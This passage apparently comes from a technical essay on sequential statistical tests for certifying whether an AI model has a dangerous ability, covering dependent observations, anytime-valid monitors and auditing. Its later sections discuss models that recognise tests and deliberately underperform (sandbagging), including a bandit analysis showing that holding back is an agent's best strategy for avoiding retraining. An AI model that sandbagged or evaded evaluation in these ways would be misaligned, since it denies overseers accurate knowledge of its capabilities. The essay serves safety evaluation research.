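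### Deployed models as dependent processes

After release, users and AI agents can also affect one another. A user who finds a prompt that works may post it online, and agents that share files or memory can reuse each other's methods. Xie argues that statisticians should therefore treat a deployed language model as a process in which each step depends on the history, rather than as a source of separate prompts and answers.

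Xie records each interaction as a prompt or context, a response, and any later feedback from a user, a tool or the environment. The probability of each response depends on the prompt and all earlier interactions, and the prompt may also depend on those interactions. These probabilities can change over time, for example when the developer updates the model or connects it to a new source of documents.

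Xie mainly questions exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations does not matter. This assumption is weaker than independence, and many methods for attaching guarantees to a model's answers rely on it. It is hard to defend when a system holds conversations with several turns, searches for documents, uses tools or edits repeatedly. Xie considers a guarantee that holds over a whole stream of interactions more relevant to deployment than a guarantee about one response. The paper also recommends basing the statistics on the observable record of interactions, because outsiders often can't see a model's internal workings.

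The paper is a position piece with no data, and the strength of the dependence surely varies. Unrelated customers who each send one question come much closer to independent trials than agents working for days in a shared workspace. But the argument does change what an evaluator has to know in order to run Wald's test. The correct likelihood ratio becomes

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t \mid \text{earlier results, danger})}{P(x_t \mid \text{earlier results, safety})},$$

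where $x_t$ is the result of attempt $t$. If an evaluator could compute this, Wald's limits on the error rates would still hold, as Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues observed. The rates of 2% and 10% are the right ones to use only when the earlier results make no difference.

Suppose a user breaks into a server with a model's help and publishes the method, and people who copy it succeed 50% of the time with a safe model and 60% with a dangerous one. Each copied success then multiplies the correct ratio by 1.2 instead of 5. After the original success and two copies, the correct ratio is 7.2, which is inside the continuation region. An evaluator who treats all three as independent gets 125 and declares the model dangerous.

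The two hypotheses were about isolated attempts, so the test does not cover how the model behaves when its users share methods. A model whose weaknesses spread so easily may still deserve the verdict, but to test that, the evaluator would need the success rates under both hypotheses after a method becomes public, and nobody has measured them.

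## Which guarantees survive when observations depend on each other?

Both error limits still hold if the evaluator computes each factor of the likelihood ratio from everything seen so far. The copied break-ins show why. A copied success multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and a copied failure by 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. A safe model succeeds in half of the copied attempts, so its average factor is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. The average is also 1 for an isolated attempt, since 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1.

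The average is always 1, because the probability under the safe hypothesis cancels when we sum over the possible results $x$ of the next trial:

$$\sum_x P(x \mid \text{past, safety}) \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{past, danger})}{P(x \mid \text{past, safety})} = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{past, danger}) = 1.$$

So whatever has already happened, a safe model's likelihood ratio stays the same on average at the next trial. This calculation doesn't require the trials to be independent.

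The mathematician Jean Ville published the bound that follows from this in 1939. Suppose the evaluator stops a safe model's test when the ratio first reaches $1/\alpha$, or after $n$ trials if it never does. The ratio started at 1, so its expected value on stopping is still 1. The runs that reached $1/\alpha$ contribute at least $1/\alpha$ times their probability to that expected value, and the other runs contribute at least zero. The probability of reaching $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$. This is true for every $n$, so it is also true when the number of trials has no limit.

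Applying Ville's inequality to the inverse of the ratio also limits the miss rate, so the boundaries of 20 and 0.01 keep both error rates in the running example within their targets. Unlike Wald's argument for his boundaries, Ville's inequality doesn't require the test to end.

The false-alarm limit also holds even if the danger hypothesis is wrong. Any prediction of the next result can go in the numerator, as long as the evaluator makes it before seeing the result, because the probabilities in any prediction add up to 1. A poor prediction makes the test slower to catch a dangerous model but causes no extra false alarms. The denominator does have to be right, though. If the evaluator keeps using 5 and 0.918 for copied attempts, a safe model's ratio roughly triples on average with each copy.

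### Counting each task once

When five runs of a task always agree, the first run multiplies the likelihood ratio by 5 or 0.918, depending on its result. The other four multiply it by 1, because both hypotheses predict their results with certainty once the first is known. Counting each task once therefore gives the correct ratio.

The usual averages of 85 trials for a safe model and 42 for a dangerous one now count tasks, so at five runs per task the test takes 425 and 210 runs on average. Running each task once saves four fifths of the runs, but the evaluator still has to write just as many tasks. With only 25 tasks, even a model that fails every one has a ratio of 0.12, far above the lower boundary, so the evaluator can flag a model but never clear one.

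If runs of the same task agree only partly, counting only the first run still gives a valid test but ignores the information in the others. The evaluator must choose the first run in advance, because counting a task as solved when any of the five runs succeeds changes the success rates under both hypotheses. The beta-binomial model uses all five runs. With a correlation of 0.5, the first success on a task multiplies the likelihood ratio by 5, and a second success in a row multiplies it by only 1.08.

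| How the evaluator scores the runs | Failed tasks needed to clear a model | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run per task | 54 | 54 |
| Five identical runs, each task counted once | 54 | 270 |
| Five runs with correlation 0.5, beta-binomial ratio | 24 | 120 |
| Five runs wrongly counted as independent | 11 | 55 |

The beta-binomial test needs fewer than half as many tasks as the test in the first row, but it relies on the assumed correlation being right. If the runs always agree, a dangerous model fails all 24 tasks 8% of the time, so the miss rate is at least 8%. An evaluator who hasn't measured the correlation is safer counting each task once.

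### What happens to the sample size

The sample-size formula and the 1948 optimality theorem no longer apply when observations depend on each other. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes the result that the statistician Tze Leung Lai proved in 1981 in place of the theorem.

Lai assumed that the sum, divided by the number of trials, settles down to a constant: $I_s$, below zero, for a safe model and $I_d$, above zero, for a dangerous one. It must also settle quickly enough. For any margin, the last trial at which the average strays outside it must have a finite expected value. Under these conditions, as both permitted error rates go to zero, Wald's test has expected sample sizes of roughly

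$$E_s(N) \approx \frac{|\ln\beta|}{|I_s|}, \qquad E_d(N) \approx \frac{|\ln\alpha|}{I_d},$$

and no other test with the same error limits does better by more than a vanishing fraction. Lai proved a similar result for Lorden's 2-SPRT at the middle success rate.

This is a weaker guarantee than the 1948 theorem, which is exact at any error rate. In the running example with independent trials, the formulas give about 90 trials for a safe model and 36 for a dangerous one, while the exact averages are 85 and 42. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, each run moves the sum less than half as much as an independent trial would. The formulas then give about 205 runs (41 tasks) for a safe model and 85 runs (17 tasks) for a dangerous one.

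The condition fails if the evaluator keeps repeating a single task. With the same correlation, a thousand straight failures on one task lower the ratio only to about 0.54, because they show little about the rest of the pool. The error limits still hold, but the test may never end. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (2024) extends Lai's result to more than two hypotheses and to evidence that doesn't build up at a steady rate, and it requires a slightly weaker form of convergence. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that the evidence must still grow faster than the logarithm of the number of trials.

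### Testing by betting

Ville's inequality applies to any e-process, not only to likelihood ratios, as the betting test of Richter and colleagues illustrated. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear general account. Before each observation, the bettor announces a payoff for every possible result, and the bettor's wealth is then multiplied by the payoff for the actual result. The bet is fair if the expected payoff is at most 1 under every probability distribution that the hypothesis allows.

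Wald's test is a bet that multiplies the stake by 5 after a success and by 0.918 after a failure. The expected payoff per unit staked is 1 if the model succeeds 2% of the time, and less if the model is safer (0.96 at a 1% success rate). The expected payoff also stays at or below 1 when the success rate changes from trial to trial, as long as the chance of success given the past never exceeds 2%. For hypotheses of this kind, which allow a range of probabilities at each step, Kurečka and colleagues prove that for every valid alarm rule there is a betting rule that raises the alarm at least as early on every run. An evaluator can therefore consider only betting rules without delaying any alarm.

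The bettor can use past results to decide what to test next and how much to stake. The evaluator can also stop when the evaluation budget runs out and resume a month later with the bettor's remaining wealth. But the bettor can't set a payoff after seeing the result, or run several strategies and report only the one that ends with the most wealth. Reporting the average of several strategies is allowed, because an average of e-processes is itself an e-process. With two equally weighted strategies and a threshold of 20, one strategy has to reach 40 if the other has lost everything.

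These guarantees fail if the hypothesis limits only the model's average success rate over a pool of tasks and the tester chooses which tasks to run. A model with a 2% success rate overall might solve every task of one rare kind. A tester who finds that kind and keeps choosing it will accumulate strong evidence of danger, although the model is safe by the stated definition. If the tester can choose tasks freely, the hypothesis has to limit the success rate on every task the tester might choose.

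### An audit that chooses its own tests

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) (a different group from the one that measured repeated runs of programming problems) state such a hypothesis in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They work with ordinary performance, where a high score is good, and define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs and has an average score below a threshold $q$. To test for a dangerous ability, an evaluator could score each failed attempt as 1 and set $q$ at 98%.

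They set up two null hypotheses. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search strategy reaches a failure mode within a budget of $m$ observations and stays in one from then on. Rejecting the model's null shows that the system has a weakness, while rejecting the auditor's null shows only that it has passed this particular audit.

For the model's null, the basic statistic (LR) is a likelihood ratio that compares a score rate of $q-\delta$ with $q$, where the auditor fixes the gap $\delta$ beforehand:

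$$E_{j:t} = \prod_{k=j}^{t} \frac{p(Y_k;\, q-\delta)}{p(Y_k;\, q)}, \qquad \text{with } j = 1,$$

where $Y_k$ is the $k$-th score. The second statistic (LR-UI) replaces $q-\delta$ with an estimate from the earlier scores, so the auditor also bets on how bad the failure is. The other two, SR-LR and SR-LR-UI, allow for an auditor who needs time to find the weak spot. They spread the initial wealth over all possible starting points, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, and track $\sum_j w_j E_{j:t}$. This resembles CUSUM, which also keeps restarting, but it limits the chance of any false alarm ever, whereas CUSUM limits only how often false alarms come. The price is a smaller stake on each start. With equal weights on 100 starting points, a single start has to reach 2,000 instead of 20, which would take up to about 55 more trials on average in the running example.

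Zhou and colleagues tried all four on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated the right and wrong answers, so they knew the system's true accuracy in each subject. The accuracy threshold was 85% and the false-alarm limit was 5%. In three settings chemistry was the weak subject, with accuracies of 25 to 40%, 50 to 75%, and 60 to 77%. In the fourth, accuracy was 92 to 96%, so there was no failure mode. They ran 100 replicates of each setting, with at most 250 observations and an auditor's budget of 40.

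The adaptive auditor retrained a small set of neural networks after each scored answer and picked its next question from where they predicted the worst performance. With this auditor, SR-LR-UI found the failure mode most often. An auditor who knew the failure mode from the start could reject the model's null hypothesis with as few as 15 to 25 observations. When there was no failure mode, no method reported one. The weaker auditors, which sampled evenly across subjects or learned a sampling plan in advance, often passed systems that had a failure mode.

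The figure of 15 to 25 would not apply to a rare ability. These failure modes had error rates of 23% or more against a limit of 15%, so errors appeared quickly. In the running example, an auditor who already knows the right tasks still needs about 42 trials, because a dangerous model succeeds on only one trial in ten.

The second experiment used real data from 81 clinical notes. A language model had extracted social information, such as housing problems and drug use, in 28 categories, and people had annotated the same notes, which gave 2,268 comparisons. Overall agreement was 88%, above the 83% threshold, but 11 of the 28 categories were below the threshold, and agreement was as low as 58% in some. Over 40 replicates, SR-LR-UI again had the highest power and used the fewest notes, except for an auditor that was told in advance which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor sampled the weak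 categories most, even though it was not given category labels.

### Why passing an audit takes longer

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject the auditor's null before observation $m$ with probability greater than $\alpha$, however good the system is. If an audit has found nothing by some earlier observation, the auditor would have seen the same results from a system in which the strategy was going to reach a failure mode at observation $m$. A test that often passed the good system early would therefore pass the other system just as often, even though the other system should fail.

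The danger verdict has no such delay, since a single failure mode disproves the model's null whenever it turns up. Wald's test can clear a model early because its danger hypothesis fixes the success rate from the first trial, so each failure counts against that hypothesis. Failures during a search don't count against it, because the auditor may be looking in the wrong place. Suppose the auditor in the running example has a search budget of 40 trials and wants a 1% miss rate for the claim that the search has reached tasks with a 10% success rate. Clearing the model then takes 94 straight failures, compared with 55 for Wald's test with the same guarantee.

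Even then, what a pass means depends on the auditor's search strategy. Zhou and colleagues show that if the strategy is certain to reach a failure mode when one exists, the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows, and a pass means that the system has no failure mode. They suggest combining expert knowledge with methods that eventually explore everything. But a finite budget can't guarantee that the search will reach a failure mode, and a search that overlooks an ability will also pass the system. They recommend a larger $m$ for high-risk uses, although their results changed little between budgets of 10 and 70.

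When an auditor writes new test questions, the guarantee covers the kinds of questions the auditor tends to write, and real users may ask different ones.

### Ratios learned from examples

These tests all assume that the evaluator can write down the probability of each score under the null. When an AI agent works through a long task, the scores come one step at a time and depend on each other in ways that nobody can write down. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) learns the ratio from examples. Another model, the verifier, scores each step of the agent's trajectory, which is its sequence of actions on one task. The monitor has to decide early whether the trajectory will fail, and the null hypothesis is that it will succeed.

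They train a simple classifier for each step, which takes all the scores so far and estimates the odds that the trajectory will fail. Dividing these odds by the odds of failure before any scores gives a likelihood ratio that accounts for the dependence between steps. If the ratio were exact, an alarm at $1/\alpha$ would have the usual guarantee.

An estimated ratio has no such guarantee, so they calibrate the alarm threshold on separate examples. They record the ratio's highest value in each of $n$ successful trajectories and set the threshold near the top of these values. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples, the false-alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$, so the overall rate is at most $\alpha+\delta$. For a total of 5%, with $\alpha$ at 4% and $\delta$ at 1%, they need at least 113 successful trajectories, and with exactly 113 the threshold is the highest value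 recorded.

Across six datasets, the calibrated version stayed within its false-alarm limit and had the most power of the methods that did so. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping unpromising trajectories kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while generating 81% as much text. The version with the fixed $1/\alpha$ threshold failed at low values of $\alpha$ on long chess games, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratios.

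Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in an independent comparison, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, which ran both versions on mathematical reasoning by two language models. For one model, the $1/\alpha$ version exceeded its limit at 5% and 10%, the levels a safety evaluator would most likely use, while the calibrated version stayed within its limit. They also tried a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when the verifier's latest score falls below a calibrated threshold. It caught somewhat fewer wrong solutions than E-valuator but flagged them earlier, after about half of the steps. All the monitors depended heavily on the quality of the verifier.

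For dangerous behavior, the null would be that a trajectory is harmless. Setting the threshold requires only harmless examples, which are plentiful, but training the classifier also requires dangerous ones, and with few of them the alarms would miss more dangerous trajectories. The guarantee also requires future trajectories to resemble the calibration examples, which is doubtful after a model update or when users try to avoid detection. The false-alarm limit applies to each trajectory separately, so with a 5% limit, a developer who monitors 1,000 harmless trajectories should expect up to about 50 false alarms.

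### Monitoring a system that keeps changing

A developer who updates a deployed system can't rely on one calibration for long. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) presents a protocol that keeps one false-alarm limit over the whole deployment, however often the operator changes the system. Its example is a question-answering service that searches documents and returns a set of possible answers. A miss is a set without the correct answer. For each version, the protocol uses fresh labeled questions to compute an allowance, an upper bound on that version's miss rate that holds with high probability.

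The monitor then bets that misses exceed the allowance. If $M_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, $b_t$ is the allowance and $\lambda_t$ the stake, the wealth is

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\{1 + \lambda_t\,(M_t - b_t)\}.$$

Wald's ratio is a special case of this wealth. If we count dangerous successes instead of misses, with an allowance of 2% and a stake of 4.08, each success multiplies the wealth by 5 and each failure multiplies it by 0.918.

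The operator must choose each new version before collecting the data that calibrate it. Every calibration, even a discarded one, must count against a single error budget $\delta_{\text{cal}}$. The operator must also fix the version, the allowance and the stake before each query arrives. The wealth carries over from version to version, and the alarm sounds when it reaches $1/\delta_e$, where $\delta_e$ is the error budget for the betting. Under these rules, the chance of any false alarm is at most $\delta_e + \delta_{\text{cal}}$.

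To prove this, Dubey and Huo define a second wealth that drops to zero as soon as a wrong allowance takes effect. Every bet behind it is fair, so by Ville's inequality it reaches $1/\delta_e$ with probability at most $\delta_e$. The real wealth differs from it only if some allowance was wrong, which has probability at most $\delta_{\text{cal}}$. Without a shared error budget, 100 independent calibrations with a 5% error rate each would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one wrong allowance. Sharing the 5% among them keeps that chance below 5%.

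The protocol's test used simulated streams of queries built from the recorded scores of Qwen2.5, a small open model. A separate audit had judged which changes in subject matter were harmful. At a total budget of 5%, all 210 streams with a harmful change set off the alarm within 5,000 queries, and none of the 222 with a harmless change or none did. After a switch to a smaller model, fresh calibration kept the miss rate at 8.9%, under the 10% target, while keeping the old model's threshold raised it to 15.4%.

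The guarantee makes the betting monitor slow to detect small changes. When the miss rate rose from 10% to 12.3% with an allowance of 10%, the monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 queries 60% of the time, compared with over 90% for a CUSUM that had been given the new rate. But the CUSUM's threshold was valid only for 5,000 queries. Over 20,000 queries with no change, CUSUM and a closely related method raised false alarms in 19 to 27% of streams, compared with 3.6% for the betting monitor.

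Because the wealth never restarts, a long safe record could delay an alarm, as it does in a single pooled test. With a fixed stake, the monitor would lose most of its wealth during the safe period. Dubey and Huo instead adjust the stake based on past results, so the monitor can bet little while misses are rare and save its wealth for later.

The protocol also needs a correct label for every query it bets on, and the questions within each version's period of use must resemble its calibration questions. The allowance can also be far above the target. With 100 calibration questions and a 10% target, one allowance came out at 17.5%, and the monitor isn't designed to detect a miss rate between 10% and 17.5%. For a rare dangerous ability, calibration takes many trials. Certifying that a new version succeeds at most 2% of the time, with a 1% chance of error, takes 228 trials without a success, and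 the evaluator has to repeat them for each new version.

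## What if every observation shares the same flaw?

Counting each task once corrects for repeated tasks, because every new task still adds information. It doesn't help when one flaw affects all the trials. The evaluators may have prompted the model badly throughout, or the tasks may leave out the skill that makes the model dangerous. The grader may always miss the kind of break-in this model attempts. The model may also recognize the test and deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. In each case a dangerous model gives the same results as a safe one, however many trials the evaluators run.

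### A floor under the likelihood ratio

Let $e$ be the chance that the evaluation would make a dangerous model look safe. A dangerous model then succeeds at the safe rate of 2% with probability $e$, and at 10% otherwise. The probability of $n$ failures in a row is $e \times 0.98^n + (1-e) \times 0.90^n$ for a dangerous model and $0.98^n$ for a safe one. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\Lambda_n = e + (1-e) \times 0.918^{\,n}.$$

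The second term shrinks towards zero as the failures accumulate, but the first stays the same, so the ratio never falls below $e$. If $e$ is 5%, a clean record can favor safety by a factor of at most 20. The lower boundary of 0.0105 requires a factor of 95, so the evaluator can never declare the model safe.

An analyst who ignores $e$ calculates a ratio of 0.010 after 54 clean trials and declares the model safe. The correct ratio is 0.060. At starting odds of 1 to 9, the analyst puts the probability of danger at about 1 in 900, when it is about 1 in 150. An unlimited number of clean trials would lower the correct probability only to about 1 in 180. The analyst's rule also clears nearly 6% of dangerous models instead of 1%.

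With a smaller $e$ of 0.5%, the evaluator needs 61 clean trials. At 1% the number is 89, and above 1.05% no number is enough. An evaluator who wants a 1% miss rate therefore has to be about 99% sure that the evaluation works before running any trials. Alternatively, the evaluator can accept a weaker standard. With the lower boundary of 0.116, which suits someone who thinks only one model in a hundred is dangerous, 32 clean trials are enough even if $e$ is 5%.

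A flaw that hides an ability hardly changes verdicts of danger, because it can't produce false successes. With some successes in the record, the ratio is $e$ plus $(1-e)$ times the ordinary likelihood ratio, so a large ratio loses only about 5%. Two successes in the first four trials give 20.1 instead of 21.1, still above the upper boundary of 19.8.

A faulty grader can. Suppose there is a chance $f$ that the grader would make a safe model look dangerous, perhaps by counting a harmless login as a break-in. If $\Lambda$ is the ordinary ratio, the correct one is

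$$\frac{\Lambda}{f\Lambda + 1 - f},$$

which never exceeds $1/f$. With $f$ at 5% the ceiling is 20, and the ordinary ratio has to reach about 1,900 before the correct one crosses 19.8. This problem is usually easier to fix, because an evaluator can replay a successful attempt and check whether the model really got into the server. Replaying a failure shows that the model failed, but not whether it could have succeeded.

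A grader that never records a success is a different problem because it affects safe models too. If this fault has a 5% chance of occurring under both hypotheses, the ratio for a record with no successes falls to 0.13 after 43 trials, then rises to 0.75 after 200. Even a safe model should have succeeded about four times by then, so the grader is probably broken.

### How large the chance might be

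Nobody has published an estimate of $e$ for a real evaluation of a dangerous ability. The available evidence mostly shows that particular flaws exist, not how often they would hide a dangerous model.

The clearest figures are for weak elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. In the running example, Wald's test often clears a model with a 5% success rate. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and this is one extreme case, and the paper suggests that newer systems may depend less on specialized tools. But it also notes that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought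 out everything a model can do.

The evaluators only have to do better than the attackers when the concern is misuse, but when a model acts on its own they have to do as well as the model itself, which is harder to establish.

Tests can also miss a danger because nobody has built tests for that level of danger. Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a model of test sensitivity. They put the danger threshold at 5 on a scale of 10. If sensitivity is constant and fairly low, the chance of never detecting that a system has crossed the threshold is just under 10%. If sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, the chance rises to about 40%. If the threshold itself is above the point where sensitivity drops, the chance is over 80%.

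If 40% were the right value of $e$, no number of clean trials could cut the odds of danger by more than a factor of 2.5. The numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible. Bova and colleagues note that AI systems may have incentives to underperform on some tests, which would reduce sensitivity at the higher levels of danger. In that case $e$ would be largest for the most dangerous models.

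### Models that recognize tests

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from deployment. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. The best were Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87 and GPT-5.4 at 0.83.

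Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice without prompting, assuming it answers honestly, which they could not check. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The results vary widely:

| Model | Finding |
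|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mentions "significantly higher than in prior models" |
| 15 reasoning models | Under 5% in every condition for 11 of them |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts |

Li and colleagues report the first result from Anthropic's documentation, and the second comes directly from Anthropic. The third is from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), and the last is from *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the model. The figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different scenarios and counting methods. Counting mentions also understates awareness, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

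These figures don't estimate $e$, because a model may recognize a test and behave no differently. But suppose a model that succeeds 10% of the time fails on purpose whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20% of the trials, its measured success rate is 8%, and Wald's test still flags it more than nine times in ten. If it recognizes 80%, the measured rate is 2%, the same as a safe model's. If the model recognized more tests as training went on, a developer testing successive checkpoints would see its success rate fall and might conclude that it was becoming safer.

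The evidence on whether recognition changes behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness across 37 open models and found that they did not reflect a single trait, so an evaluator can't determine $e$ from any one score. Much of this research concerns how willing a model is to misbehave, and sandbagging on a test of ability may follow a different pattern.

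Some evaluators have already decided that a clean result was weak evidence. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the evaluation group Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model very often mentioned being in a test. Apollo did not think that further testing of this kind would provide much evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for a similar reason.

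Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company chose not to report full results from a suite of extreme scenarios because the model showed clear signs of recognizing all three types. The suite consisted of many variants of those three scenarios, so Anthropic expected the awareness to be high throughout. In the formula, adding more variants would have increased $n$ without changing $e$.

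### Positive controls

Adaptive campaigns need to be checked against a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. The same check can reveal flaws in other evaluations. If the control succeeds about as often as it should, the tasks are solvable, the grader records successes, and the elicitation works on at least one model. A single control is enough to expose a grader that never records a success.

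It takes many more controls to show that $e$ is small. Suppose the evaluation flags every dangerous model used as a control. If we ignore ordinary misses and treat the controls as a random sample of dangerous models, ten of them show with 95% confidence only that $e$ is below 26%. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 controls, and showing that it is below the 1.05% needed for a safety verdict takes 284. No developer is likely to have 284 different dangerous models, and those it has may be variants of one or two originals, which would provide less evidence than independent models.

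The controls also have to resemble the model under test. Kaur warns that if the model behaves differently when it infers it is in an evaluation, the success rate on a control overstates how well the evaluation works. A model trained to show a dangerous ability has no reason to hide it. Positive controls are therefore good for catching faults in the tasks, tools and grader, but they provide little evidence about sandbagging.

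### Evidence with different flaws

An evaluator can also combine evaluations that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Suppose two evaluations each have a 5% chance of making a dangerous model look safe, and their flaws are independent. The combined ratio is the product of the separate ones, so its floor is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The evaluator can then declare the model safe after 34 clean trials in each evaluation, 68 in all, though neither evaluation would be enough alone.

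This depends on the flaws being almost completely independent. If each evaluation still has a 5% chance of failing, but a single cause has a 1% chance of making both fail, the floor is about 1.2%. That is above the lower boundary, so the evaluator can't declare safety even though most of the flaws are independent.

Sandbagging is an obvious common cause. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is in a test, that strategy shapes all the results, and an evaluator can't learn more about the model's danger from them together than from the strategy itself. Running ten different benchmarks would therefore not help much. The evaluator needs evidence that the model's strategy can't control so easily, such as measurements of its internal activity or the results of further training.

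*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that the model behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outside evaluator can do this only with access to the model's internals. Such evidence is also hard to weigh. Kaur's formulas cover pass-or-fail tests, and Kaur leaves open how to weigh findings about a model's internals or combine them with test results.

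### Tests for sandbagging

The evaluator could also check for sandbagging directly and count the result as evidence. Suppose sandbagging is the only flaw, $e$ is 5%, and the check never flags an honest model. A clean result would then lower the floor below 0.0105 only if the check catches more than 79% of sandbagging models. If it sometimes flags honest models, it has to catch even more.

Current methods seem to fall well short of this. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team prepare five models, some of them trained to underperform on certain tests, and had another team try to identify the sandbaggers. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and flagging all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than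 random guessing would on average. The study was too small to estimate error rates, and the first team was trying to fool the second, which would not happen if a model came to sandbag by accident.

Removing sandbagging worked much better than detecting it. Training the models on a single correct demonstration of the task restored all the sandbaggers to full performance. It also improved some honest models, so it was unreliable as a detector. This matters less for a test of dangerous ability, because the evaluator can run Wald's test on the trained version without knowing whether the original was sandbagging or just badly prompted. The training may make the model look more dangerous than it is for ordinary users, but that errs on the side of caution.

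The method requires a correct example of the dangerous task itself, because training on demonstrations of other tasks did not work. Such an example may not exist for an ability that no human has. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their models, which had been taught to underperform, may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

A purely statistical test for sandbagging is possible in principle. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that scores points for dangerous answers over 50 tasks. If its total reaches a threshold, the developer withdraws or retrains it. Otherwise, it can do as it likes for some time afterwards. They calculated that the agent's best strategy is to hold back, and used a likelihood ratio to compare the scores of an agent following that strategy with those of an agent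 that isn't capable.

With a lenient threshold of 500 points, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100 points, which allows only one extremely dangerous answer, it was almost useless when the agent expected 100 steps of freedom after the evaluation. To pass a stricter threshold, a sandbagging agent has to imitate an incapable one more closely. If the imitation is perfect, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many scores the evaluator collects.

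Dyer and colleagues suggest hiding from the agent how strict the threshold is and how much freedom would follow. Their test assumes that the evaluator knows the sandbagging strategy exactly, and they point out that a capable agent might anticipate the test and choose a different strategy.
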